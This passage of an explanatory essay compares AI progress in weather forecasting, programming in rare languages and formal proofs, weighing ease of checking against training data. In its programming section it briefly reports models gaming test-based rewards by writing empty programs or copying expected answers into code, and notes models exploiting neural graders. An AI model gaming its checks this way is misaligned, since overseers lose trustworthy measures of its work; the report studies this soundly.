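3. It predicts how each number will change over the next six hours, which gives a new snapshot.
4. A program subtracts the prediction from ERA5's record of what happened, squares the differences and takes a weighted average. Training adjusts the network to reduce this average.
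5. Later in training, the network receives its own predictions as input for up to 12 steps in a row, or three days. It then has to cope with the errors it has made along the way.

A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps and less than a minute on one chip. The network trained for about four weeks on 32 chips, on weather data from 1979 to 2017. That period contains about 57,000 six-hour steps, far fewer than AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. But each step provides millions of correct values for measuring the prediction's error, whereas a chess game ends in a single result.

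Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with ECMWF's main single forecast, HRES, on weather from after the training period. They used 1,380 targets, made up of 69 combinations of quantity and height at 20 forecast lengths. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of them. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had been given the least weight in training. With the two highest levels excluded, GraphCast did significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining 1,180 targets.

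These scores can favour a blurred forecast over a realistic one. Suppose a storm with winds of 60 metres a second is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the other will stay calm. A forecast of 30 for both towns has a squared error of 900 in each. A forecast of 60 for one town and 0 for the other has no error half of the time and a squared error of 3,600 in each town the other half, or 1,800 on average. The blurred forecast has half the average squared error, even though neither town will see winds of 30. GraphCast's longer-range forecasts are blurry in this way. To check whether this explained its lead, Lam and colleagues blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that gave it the best score, and GraphCast still scored better on 88.0% of targets.

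### AI forecasts in daily use

ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own learned model, AIFS, on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather, followed on 1 July. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble outperformed physical models by up to 20% on measures such as surface temperature. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reported that typical errors were 5–15% lower for forecasts several days ahead. AIFS also located tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimated their strength. ECMWF launched the second version on 12 May 2026, adding forecasts of waves and snow cover that were better than the physical model's (ECMWF, 2026).

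The physical model still runs alongside AIFS. Learned models have mostly depended on it for both the archive they train on and the estimate of current weather from which each forecast starts.

The largest gains are in hurricane forecasting. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a DeepMind model trained on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a 10-megabyte table of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts missed the storm's position by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physical ensemble. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were also better than those of a specialised American hurricane model, by as much as physical models had improved in about ten years.

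The table of cyclones makes up about one part in two million of the training data by size. When the researchers trained a version without it, the track forecasts lost about six hours of useful warning at long range. Coarse global data understate a cyclone's peak winds, so the table supplied information that the 20 terabytes lacked.

The US National Hurricane Center began using forecasts from DeepMind's model in its own during the 2025 season. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald reports that the model outperformed the centre's official forecasts and almost every physical model that year. Alet and colleagues report that forecasters at other World Meteorological Organization cyclone centres have adopted it too. Physical models are still useful for forecasting storm intensity. In the researchers' tests, adding DeepMind's model to the US centre's usual average of several models cut track errors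 by 28% but intensity errors by only 6%.

### Training without the strongest storms

The record of real forecasting can't show how a model would have performed with different training data, but Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed every snapshot containing a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5), a quarter of the training data. As a control, they removed a quarter of the snapshots at random but kept all the strong cyclones. For other versions, they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean. They trained 25 models, five on each of five training sets, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

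| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| everything | fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| a random quarter removed | about as good |
| strong cyclones removed everywhere | far too weak |
| strong cyclones removed in one ocean | partly successful in that ocean |

The versions trained without strong cyclones failed badly on Hurricane Lee in 2023. The lower the air pressure at a storm's centre, the stronger the storm, and this experiment set the threshold for Category 5 at 970 hectopascals. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions fell below that threshold. Every forecast from the versions without strong cyclones first showed Lee weakening, and none fell below 980. Forecasters relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

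The experiment kept the network, the amount of training and the scoring rule the same, and a control ruled out the smaller data set as the cause. The usual scores for global weather also came out the same. Strong cyclones are so rare that they hardly affect an average, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The versions trained without one ocean's storms did better because they could learn from cyclones elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but they work differently, and including them in the training data didn't help. The same group found a similar pattern in the flooding of Dubai in April 2024. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERA5's 12-hour rainfall around the city peaked at 60 millimetres, when the most for that area in the training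 data was 33. GraphCast and AIFS still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms with as much rain in other regions, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

Record-breaking weather is a wider test of the same weakness. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind in a grid square broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records alone, though one heatwave can set many. HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, another learned model, at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts could not go far beyond the old record.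 The equations in a physical model such as HRES still apply beyond that point.

Zhang and colleagues tested models that produce a single forecast and mostly train on squared error, so some of the weakness may come from the scoring rule. Newer models produce many forecasts and train on a different score:

average distance from the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of forecasts.

In the example of the two towns, a large ensemble in which half the forecasts have the storm hitting each town scores 30 − 15 = 15 in either place. An ensemble that always predicts 30 scores 30, which is worse. The blurred forecast no longer gets the best score. Predicting a realistic range of storms now improves the score, although the outcome is no easier to observe.

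Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated models of this newer kind on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, which has the same basic design as DeepMind's cyclone model, predicted the storm's location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, did so for 78%. Both underestimated peak winds. The study is good evidence that AI can forecast dangerous storms, but most of those storms resemble earlier ones in the archive, and it doesn't test what Sun and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues expect the newer models to have trouble with unprecedented weather too, because they learn from the same history.

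More computing may not help much with this. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy improved with model size and training, then tested the trend with two runs that used about 5 and 38 times as much computing as their largest earlier run. Both were less accurate than projected, and the researchers suspect that the size and resolution of ERA5 are starting to limit accuracy. ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* reports that work has begun on ERA5's successor, ERA6, which could add detail but would not increase the number of Category 5 storms since 1979.

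### Seasons, climates and earthquakes

Forecasts further ahead take longer to check, and they also leave fewer past cases to learn from. The 39 years that GraphCast trained on contain very different numbers of each:

| What the forecast covers | Wait for the outcome | Separate cases in 39 years |
|---|---|---|
| the next six hours | 6 hours | about 57,000 |
| the next ten days | 10 days | about 1,400 |
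| the average of a winter | 3 months | 39 |
| the average climate of 30 years | 30 years | 1 |

The effects of slow checking and scarce data are therefore hard to separate here. A third limit is physical. Small errors in the starting conditions grow until they make the forecast useless, and Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes cannot be predicted beyond about 15 days. Past that limit, even instant checking would not improve a forecast for a particular day. The practical limit was about ten days when they wrote, and they attribute about half of the possible improvement to better models and half to better starting conditions.

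Averages over weeks or months can still be predictable, mainly because the oceans change slowly. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) calls the third and fourth weeks ahead a very challenging range. It rates the skill of the year's seasonal forecasts as modest, partly because the tropical Pacific was in neither a strong El Niño nor a strong La Niña, the warm and cold phases that shift weather around the world. Seasonal forecasts take just as long to check in an El Niño year, so this variation in skill comes from the atmosphere and ocean. Data still matter, though, since 39 winters include only a few strong El Niños.

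Climate projections seem to be the hardest to check, because there is only one past record to test them against and new results take decades to arrive. Developers get around this by training a model on short steps, as GraphCast does, and then running it over many simulated years. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such models from six groups. The models were trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using observed sea temperatures. They reproduced the past climate about as well as a conventional physical model, although some underestimated the warming.

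The organisers withheld carbon dioxide levels from the models. These levels rise so steadily that a model can use them to identify the year and memorise when the major El Niños happened. Because there is only one historical record to learn from, a model can score well on past data for reasons that won't help it predict the future.

The models' predictions diverged when researchers simulated oceans 2°C and 4°C warmer, and no observations exist to show which model is right. Physical climate models offer a plausible range, but they are also predictions. For a much warmer world, we therefore lack both the data and a way to check predictions, and the laws of physics are the main reason to trust any answer. The verifier's law and the data explanation both predict trouble here, so the result doesn't favor either one.

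Earthquake forecasts are easy to check once the forecast period ends, because seismometers measure the time, place and size of an earthquake within minutes. Forecasters can say how often earthquakes of a given size strike a region and how quickly aftershocks die away, but they have made little progress in predicting individual large earthquakes. In 1985 the US Geological Survey gave a 95% chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, California, by 1993, but the earthquake didn't happen until 2004.

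AI hasn't changed earthquake forecasting much so far. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a neural network with 13,451 adjustable numbers to predict where aftershocks would occur. A year later Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its accuracy with a formula that had two. A shortage of recorded outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because small earthquakes are plentiful. It does matter for the largest earthquakes, since only about one of magnitude 8 or more occurs worldwide each year.

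Seismologists have nothing like ERA5 for the ground. A weather model starts from a good estimate of the whole atmosphere, but no instrument can measure the stress along a fault many kilometres down. Measuring it might improve earthquake forecasts a great deal. But large earthquakes may begin just as small ones do, which would make their size impossible to predict until they were under way. Parkfield gives some support to this second possibility. It was one of the most closely monitored faults in the world by 2004, yet instruments recorded no clear warning before that year's earthquake.

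## Programming in common and rare languages

A program that adds up a column of figures should print the same total in Python or Fortran, so the same tests can grade both. But people have published far more Python than Fortran. Researchers can therefore keep the problems and tests the same while changing the language, and with it the amount of training data. If ease of checking mattered most, AI would do about equally well in every language.

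### From AlphaCode to the 2026 olympiad

Most early evidence of AI's skill at programming comes from contests. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode placed, on average, near the middle of human competitors in contests on the website Codeforces. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem, threw out those that failed the examples in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten of the rest. Two years later, a model that OpenAI trained specifically for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, also placed near the middle.

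OpenAI then dropped the special training and did much better. Its 2025 system, a group of general models, finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. At that year's World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that GPT-5 solved 11 of them and an experimental model solved the hardest, which no human team solved, on its ninth submission. Google's system reached gold-medal level, though TechSpot notes that neither company officially entered.

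In August 2026 a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 on the new IOI problems, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) puts the gold medal threshold at 361.12. The best of nearly 400 human contestants scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026).

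In programming contests, AI went from average to better than every contestant in about four years. The verifier's law predicts such fast progress because the solutions are very easy to check. But contestants mostly write in C++, which has plenty of published code, and AI companies have used these contests as a showcase, so the data and attention explanations predict the same result.

### How tests grade a program and train a model

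A contest judge is itself a program, and it works through a few steps:

1. It compiles the submission, which means translating it into instructions that the computer can run. If the submission breaks the language's rules, this step fails.
2. It runs the program on an input that the contestant hasn't seen, with a time limit.
3. It compares the program's output with a stored correct output.
4. It repeats this for the remaining tests. At the ICPC, one failure is enough to reject the program. The IOI gives partial credit for passing some groups of tests.

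The tests have to stay hidden because a program could otherwise print the stored answers. They also have to be thorough. Suppose the task is to print "True" if a whole number isn't prime and "False" if it is, and the only tests are 2 and 10. A program that prints "True" only for numbers above 2 passes both tests but gets 3 wrong.

*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge of this kind to provide verifiable rewards for almost any language. The judge checks only what a program prints, so adding a language takes little more than a few lines specifying how to install and run it. In training, the model writes 32 programs for each problem. Each program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and training then proceeds as it did for DeepSeek-R1.

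The researchers tried partial credit and gave it up. Models rewarded for programs that ran without errors tended to learn to write empty ones, and models rewarded for passing only the public tests tended to copy the expected answers into the code. A program that runs without errors may be no closer to being correct, whereas AlphaEvolve's hexagon score was harder to exploit because it measured the goal itself.

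Checking adds little to the cost of training. One pass through the 5,369 training problems produces about 172,000 programs. *Selective Left-Shift* (Samaraweera, Supun and Perera, 2026) puts the computing cost of such a pass at about $320, or roughly a fifth of a cent per program, including the cost of writing it.

Feedback is also useful after training. A small Nemotron model scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems before any contest training and 291 afterwards. With a procedure for writing, evaluating and revising many programs, it scored 468, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. The larger model behind the 2026 system learned from worked solutions in its contest training, without reinforcement learning, though its earlier training may well have included tests.

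### The same problems in rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is the closest natural experiment on code data. It contains 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Each problem has six tests, and a program had to pass all of them. Five leading models attempted the problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or puzzles. The models received documentation for the esoteric languages.

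| Language | What a program consists of | Public repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | ordinary code | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | eight symbols that control a strip of memory | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | symbols on a grid, which the computer can follow in several directions | 86 | 11.2% |
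| Unlambda | nested functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | the dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

The scores are the best that any model achieved with any of five prompting methods. All the successes in the rare languages came from the easiest 20 problems. Showing the models three solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points.

The problems, tests and models were the same throughout, so how easy the answers are to check can't explain the gap. The number of public repositories (online collections of code) might, since Python has between about 340 and 62,000 times as many as the rare languages. But among the rare languages, scores don't consistently rise with the number of repositories. Brainfuck has 24 times as many repositories as Befunge-98 but a lower score. Whitespace also has more than Befunge-98, but no model solved any of the problems in it.

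These languages are hard by design, which could also explain the low scores. Adding two numbers in Python takes only `a + b`. In Brainfuck, one way is `[->+<]`, a loop that repeatedly subtracts one from a memory cell and adds one to its neighbour until the first cell is zero. People find this hard too. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't reduce models to scores near zero, because models have won olympiad medals and found new algorithms. This reply is weak because success at hard mathematics doesn't show that a model with plenty of Brainfuck to learn from would find it easy. They concede that settling the question would require testing models that had seen different amounts of an invented language.

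### Ordinary languages with less published code

Languages designed for practical work provide a fairer comparison. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, asked five models to solve 3,011 problems in nine such languages. The title refers to the saying that the rich get richer. The problems came from LeetCode, a practice website that checks solutions with hidden tests. The rarer languages include Erlang, which came out of the telephone industry, and Racket, which is popular in teaching and research.

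| Language | Repositories with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 67.9% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 68.7% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 50.2% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 51.8% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.3% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 17.1% |

The gap is smaller than in EsoLang-Bench but still large, and deliberately awkward language design can't explain it. Scores are also far from proportional to the amount of code. Go has about a quarter as many popular repositories as Python, and DeepSeek-V3 scored only three points lower in it. The steep drop comes between Rust and Erlang, which suggests that a model needs a certain amount of code to learn a language, and that additional code helps less and less after that.

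The errors models make in rare languages reflect a lack of familiarity. In Erlang, 94% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs failed to compile. The gap between common and rare languages is also wider on hard problems. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89% of the easy problems in Python and 49% in Erlang, but 59% of the hard ones in Python and 5% in Erlang.

Some of the gap may have other causes. Erlang and Racket favour a style of programming that avoids changing stored values, while many LeetCode problems lend themselves to solutions that change them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in Erlang than in Racket, even though Erlang has more repositories, and its predecessor solved no problems in Erlang. A repeated formatting error could partly explain scores that low. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do.

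Python and Erlang differ in more than the amount of code available. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on code needs carefully built test environments, and that the expertise to build them is scarce for less common languages. Models may be better at Python because they were pretrained on more Python code, because they have had more reinforcement learning with Python tests, or both.

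### Agents that wrote Python to produce Brainfuck

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) was a follow-up that let models check their own work. It reused the 80 problems in four of the five rare languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. Six agents could edit files, keep them from one problem to the next and run their code any number of times. Each agent had three submissions per problem, and each submission returned only the number of hidden tests passed.

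GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across the four languages, though it scored no higher than 11.2% in any of them in the original study. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged only 11.3%. The six agents scored within seven points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs that are all in Python.

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand, a technique called metaprogramming. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed all six. In Python, the model could name each memory cell and reuse the code for printing a number. When it wrote Brainfuck directly, it had to track every position itself, and one wrong symbol could spoil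 everything after it.

When the researchers then forbade generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Together with the original study, these results form a series for one model on the same problems and tests.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| write one answer from the documentation | 2 |
| revise its answer over up to five rounds of feedback | 5 |
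| work as an agent and run code freely, without generators | 29 |
| work as an agent and run code freely, with generators | 79 |

The rise from 5 to 29 is probably mostly due to easier checking, though the agent could also keep its files and reuse earlier work. These results fit the law better than those of the original study, in which the researchers could easily run the tests but the model had little or no chance to learn from them. Unlimited checking wasn't enough by itself, however, since Kimi K2.5 could also run its code without limit and solved 4 of the 80 problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom at every limit the researchers tried, from three runs per problem to unlimited runs.

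The rise from 29 to 79 is a case of transfer, because it came from skill in a different language. Any familiar language would apparently work in place of Python, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust. The large stock of code in popular languages therefore helped with a language that has hardly any. How much of that skill came from training on existing code and how much from practice against tests is unclear, because the popular languages have had more of both.

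Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 Brainfuck problems when given written advice to use generators. It solved 64 when the researchers supplied a small library of Python helper code that contained no solutions. With the same library, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Haiku only went from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use such tools but had trouble building them.

This kind of transfer is possible because a computer can translate a Python procedure into Brainfuck exactly. Researchers have no such translation from protein structures to RNA structures, so a shortage of RNA data is harder to overcome. Even in programming, the agents had mostly worked around the gap between common and rare languages, since GPT-5.4 still failed most problems when it had to write Brainfuck directly.

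### Training against tests in rare languages

*Agnostics* tested whether practice can close the gap. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, separately in five ordinary but less common languages, using the same problems and judge each time. They then measured how often its first attempt solved a new contest problem. The second column gives each language's share of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code in which Python makes up 3.56%.

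| Language | Share of the collection | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 0.53% | 11% | 23% |
| R | 0.35% | 10% | 15% |
| Julia | 0.10% | 10% | 22% |
| Fortran | 0.07% | 0% | 15% |
| OCaml | about 0.5% or less | 1% | 7% |

The model improved in every language, and the gains didn't follow the amount of published code. Fortran had the smallest known share of that code and the largest gain. The amount of code seems to have affected the model's starting score more than how much it gained from tests. That fits the version of the law about speed, although the results cover only five languages and the final scores are still low.

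Much of what the model learned was the language itself. In a sample of its OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, while the share with flawed logic rose from 18% to 25%, probably because deeper mistakes show up once a program runs. A language model classified the errors, so the figures are approximate.

Practice against tests also worked better than imitating a stronger model. The small model scored 3% after being trained to copy nearly 2,000 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 15% after practice. Sonnet 4 itself scored 12%.

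The model can learn from this practice only if it sometimes succeeds. Before training, only 0.09% of the small model's Fortran programs passed their tests. At that rate, a group of 32 attempts would contain a success about 3% of the time, which was enough for learning to begin. Two even smaller models didn't improve in this kind of training, possibly because the problems were too hard for them.

Samaraweera and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning stalls when a model's programs almost never compile, so they first trained the model on examples. They had stronger models write solutions and kept only those that passed their tests. Training on fewer than 1,000 examples per language cut the share of Julia programs with syntax or compilation errors from 45.9% to 0.6%. They then used reinforcement learning on about 500 problems near the limit of the model's ability.

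Samaraweera and colleagues have better evidence for the remedy than for the stall. They tried skipping the examples only in Julia, in a run that also used problems of random difficulty, and the rewards became more erratic but didn't vanish. *Agnostics* had already raised the same model, Qwen 3 8B, from 9% to 25% in Julia without such examples. The two teams also used different group sizes. At a success rate of 0.09%, Samaraweera and colleagues' groups of eight attempts would contain a success only 0.7% of the time. Unless the success rate is exactly zero, the point at which training fails therefore depends on how many attempts a developer can run.

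In Julia, the full method scored 39.2% on the same contest problems, higher than *Agnostics*. It also gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, but ignored any group without a fully correct program, which made the partial credit harder to exploit. The model started with almost no knowledge of Ballerina, a language for cloud software from the researchers' company, WSO2.

| Qwen 3 8B in Ballerina | Simple problems | Contest problems |
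|---|---|---|
| before training | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| after learning from examples | 56.0% | 9.9% |
| after practice against tests as well | 49.7% | 25.0% |

The examples accounted for most of the improvement on simple problems, where the main difficulty is knowing the language, while practice against tests helped more on the contest problems. The examples also depended on easy checking, because they were programs from stronger models that had passed tests. A compiler and a set of tests can therefore help produce training data that people never published, as long as some model can already write a correct program occasionally.

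## Mathematics from olympiads to open conjectures

Tests can show that a program works on some inputs, but a formal proof covers every case, and computers have been able to check such proofs since around 1970. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created one of the first systems for this, Automath, and by 1977 a member of his group had used it to check a whole textbook on the foundations of analysis. Easy, exact checking was not enough to make mathematics one of AI's first successes. For the next forty years, programs that searched for proofs on their own found few that interested mathematicians. The best-known exception dates from 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s, after about eight days of computing.

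### What Lean checks

Most of the recent AI results involve Lean, a programming language and proof checker that dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A theorem in Lean can fit on one line:

`theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` is the statement that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* for any two natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. If the statement ended in `b + b`, the kernel would reject this proof.

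The statement of a famous conjecture can be almost as short. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a project that included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In Mathlib it looks like this:

`∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2`

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is one half. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but in Lean it must still have some value there. The hypothesis matters because the zeros of the zeta function govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

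The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which caused a short spike in the number found in Lean and other proof assistants. Lean's developers recommend exporting each proof and running it through several independently written checkers, and Breitner built one that comes with a proof of its correctness. Breitner hasn't yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

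### Why a checker wasn't enough

A proof checker can only check proofs written in its own formal language. Checking such a proof took very little effort, but translating an ordinary proof into that language used to take an enormous amount. Thomas Hales's project to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than a decade and finished in 2014.

A program that writes formal proofs directly avoids the translation but has to find the proof. A 20-step proof with 100 plausible options at each step would have 10⁴⁰ possible sequences. Lean immediately rejects an illegal step and shows what is left to prove after a legal one, but a legal step may lead nowhere. Mathematicians use experience to narrow the options, and programs had no good way to acquire that experience until language models could learn it from text.

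In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained language models to write proofs for Metamath, another checker. A model that started from scratch proved about 32% of the test theorems. A model of the same size that had first learned from mathematical papers, forum posts and code proved about 43%. Both models had the same checker and learned from the same library of proofs, so the difference came from pretraining on that text.

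The formal libraries are recent. Volunteers started Mathlib in 2017 and had added about 200,000 theorems by 2025, which gave AI systems examples to learn from and results to cite. Interest among leading mathematicians grew around the same time. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, asked Lean users to check a difficult proof he wasn't entirely sure of, and they finished in 2022. The data and attention explanations therefore account for the long wait better than the verifier's law does. A defender of the law could still answer that a check that only accepts or rejects gives little guidance, as factoring has shown.

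### AlphaProof and the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours.

DeepMind began with geometry in January 2024 with AlphaGeometry, which combined a program that deduces facts about a figure with a language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw. To make training data, a program drew random figures, deduced everything it could about each one and traced which parts of the figure each fact depended on. This produced 100 million examples without any human proofs. On 30 past olympiad problems, the deduction program solved 14 by itself and 25 with the model's suggestions.

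AlphaProof, from July 2024, tackled the other subjects in Lean:

1. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because a wrong translation is still a problem that Lean can judge.
2. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement one step at a time, with a search similar to AlphaZero's. Lean showed after each step what remained to prove.
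3. Whenever Lean accepted a complete proof, training made the steps in it more likely.
4. For a hard contest problem, the system generated a large number of variants, many of them easier, and trained on those before solving the original.

The last step addresses success rates near zero. Lean can't rank two failed proofs of a hard theorem, but a system that has just proved an easier version is probably closer to proving the full one. Proving easier versions in effect gave AlphaProof partial credit, even though Lean only checks whether a proof is correct.

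AlphaProof solved three problems at the 2024 IMO, including one that only five contestants solved, and an improved AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. The comparison with contestants is loose because people translated the problems into Lean first and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, according to the timeline of Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean.

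A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold-medal level with general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, within the contestants' time limit. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, used Lean instead.

| System | Form of the proofs | Judge | Result | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Lean and a geometry language | proof checkers, then two mathematicians | 28 of 42 points | 3 and 5 |
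| OpenAI's model, 2025 | prose | three former IMO medallists | 35 of 42 points | 6 |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | prose | the olympiad's own graders | 35 of 42 points | 6 |
| Harmonic's Aristotle, 2025 | mostly Lean | Lean | five of six problems | 6 |

Comparing 2024 with 2025 would put Lean at an unfair disadvantage, because the language models had also improved. The three results from 2025 are a better test because they cover the same problems in the same month. The systems with an exact checker and those without one solved the same five problems. Every missed problem in the table was in combinatorics, which is often awkward to express in Lean. But the prose systems also missed the 2025 problem, so that awkwardness can't fully explain the misses.

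Systems that write proofs in prose had one big advantage because people have written far more mathematics in English than in Lean, just as they have written far more code in Python than in Erlang or Fortran. The extra data seems to have made up for the weaker checks on prose proofs.

### Graders for proofs in prose

A final answer is easy to check, but an olympiad proof can reach the right answer and still have a gap in its reasoning. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the 2025 system (not the Jason Wei of the verifier's law), said the submissions were hard to verify and that progress on them required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". Google said it had used new reinforcement learning techniques with data on theorem proving, and had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to learn from. Neither company explained how it scored the proofs during training.

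DeepSeek did explain its method for a similar system, DeepSeekMath-V2, in November 2025. Experts first marked a set of proofs with 0, ½ or 1, and DeepSeek trained a language model to review each proof and predict its mark. This reviewer could predict the right mark while reporting faults that weren't there, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the faults were real. It then used the reviewer's marks to reward a model for writing good proofs, and also rewarded that model for assessing its own work honestly. As the proofs got harder to judge, DeepSeek ran many reviews of each one and used their combined verdict as a new training label. The final system also solved five of the six problems from 2025.

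DeepSeek had avoided neural graders when it trained R1, because models learned to exploit them. More effort went into the grader this time. The experts' marks are stored labels, which Jason Wei's law counts as a way to make a task verifiable, and this weakens the prose route as a counterexample to the law. The prose route is still evidence against the idea that progress needs an exact check.

A grader's mistakes matter more on harder problems. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of faulty ones. If half of a model's proofs are correct, about 90% of the accepted ones are correct. If only one proof in 200 is correct, under 5% of the accepted ones are. Combining several reviews helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. A noisy grader may therefore be good enough for contest problems that a strong model often solves, but nearly useless for an open conjecture,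 where almost every attempt fails. An exact checker avoids this problem because it accepts no faulty proofs.

### Open conjectures in 2026

The first of the year's famous results concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite after a finite time. According to De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI had solved the problem. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, reports that the proof showed that blow-up can happen and that OpenAI released a Lean version with it.

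In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. If they are right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem stated in Lean, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

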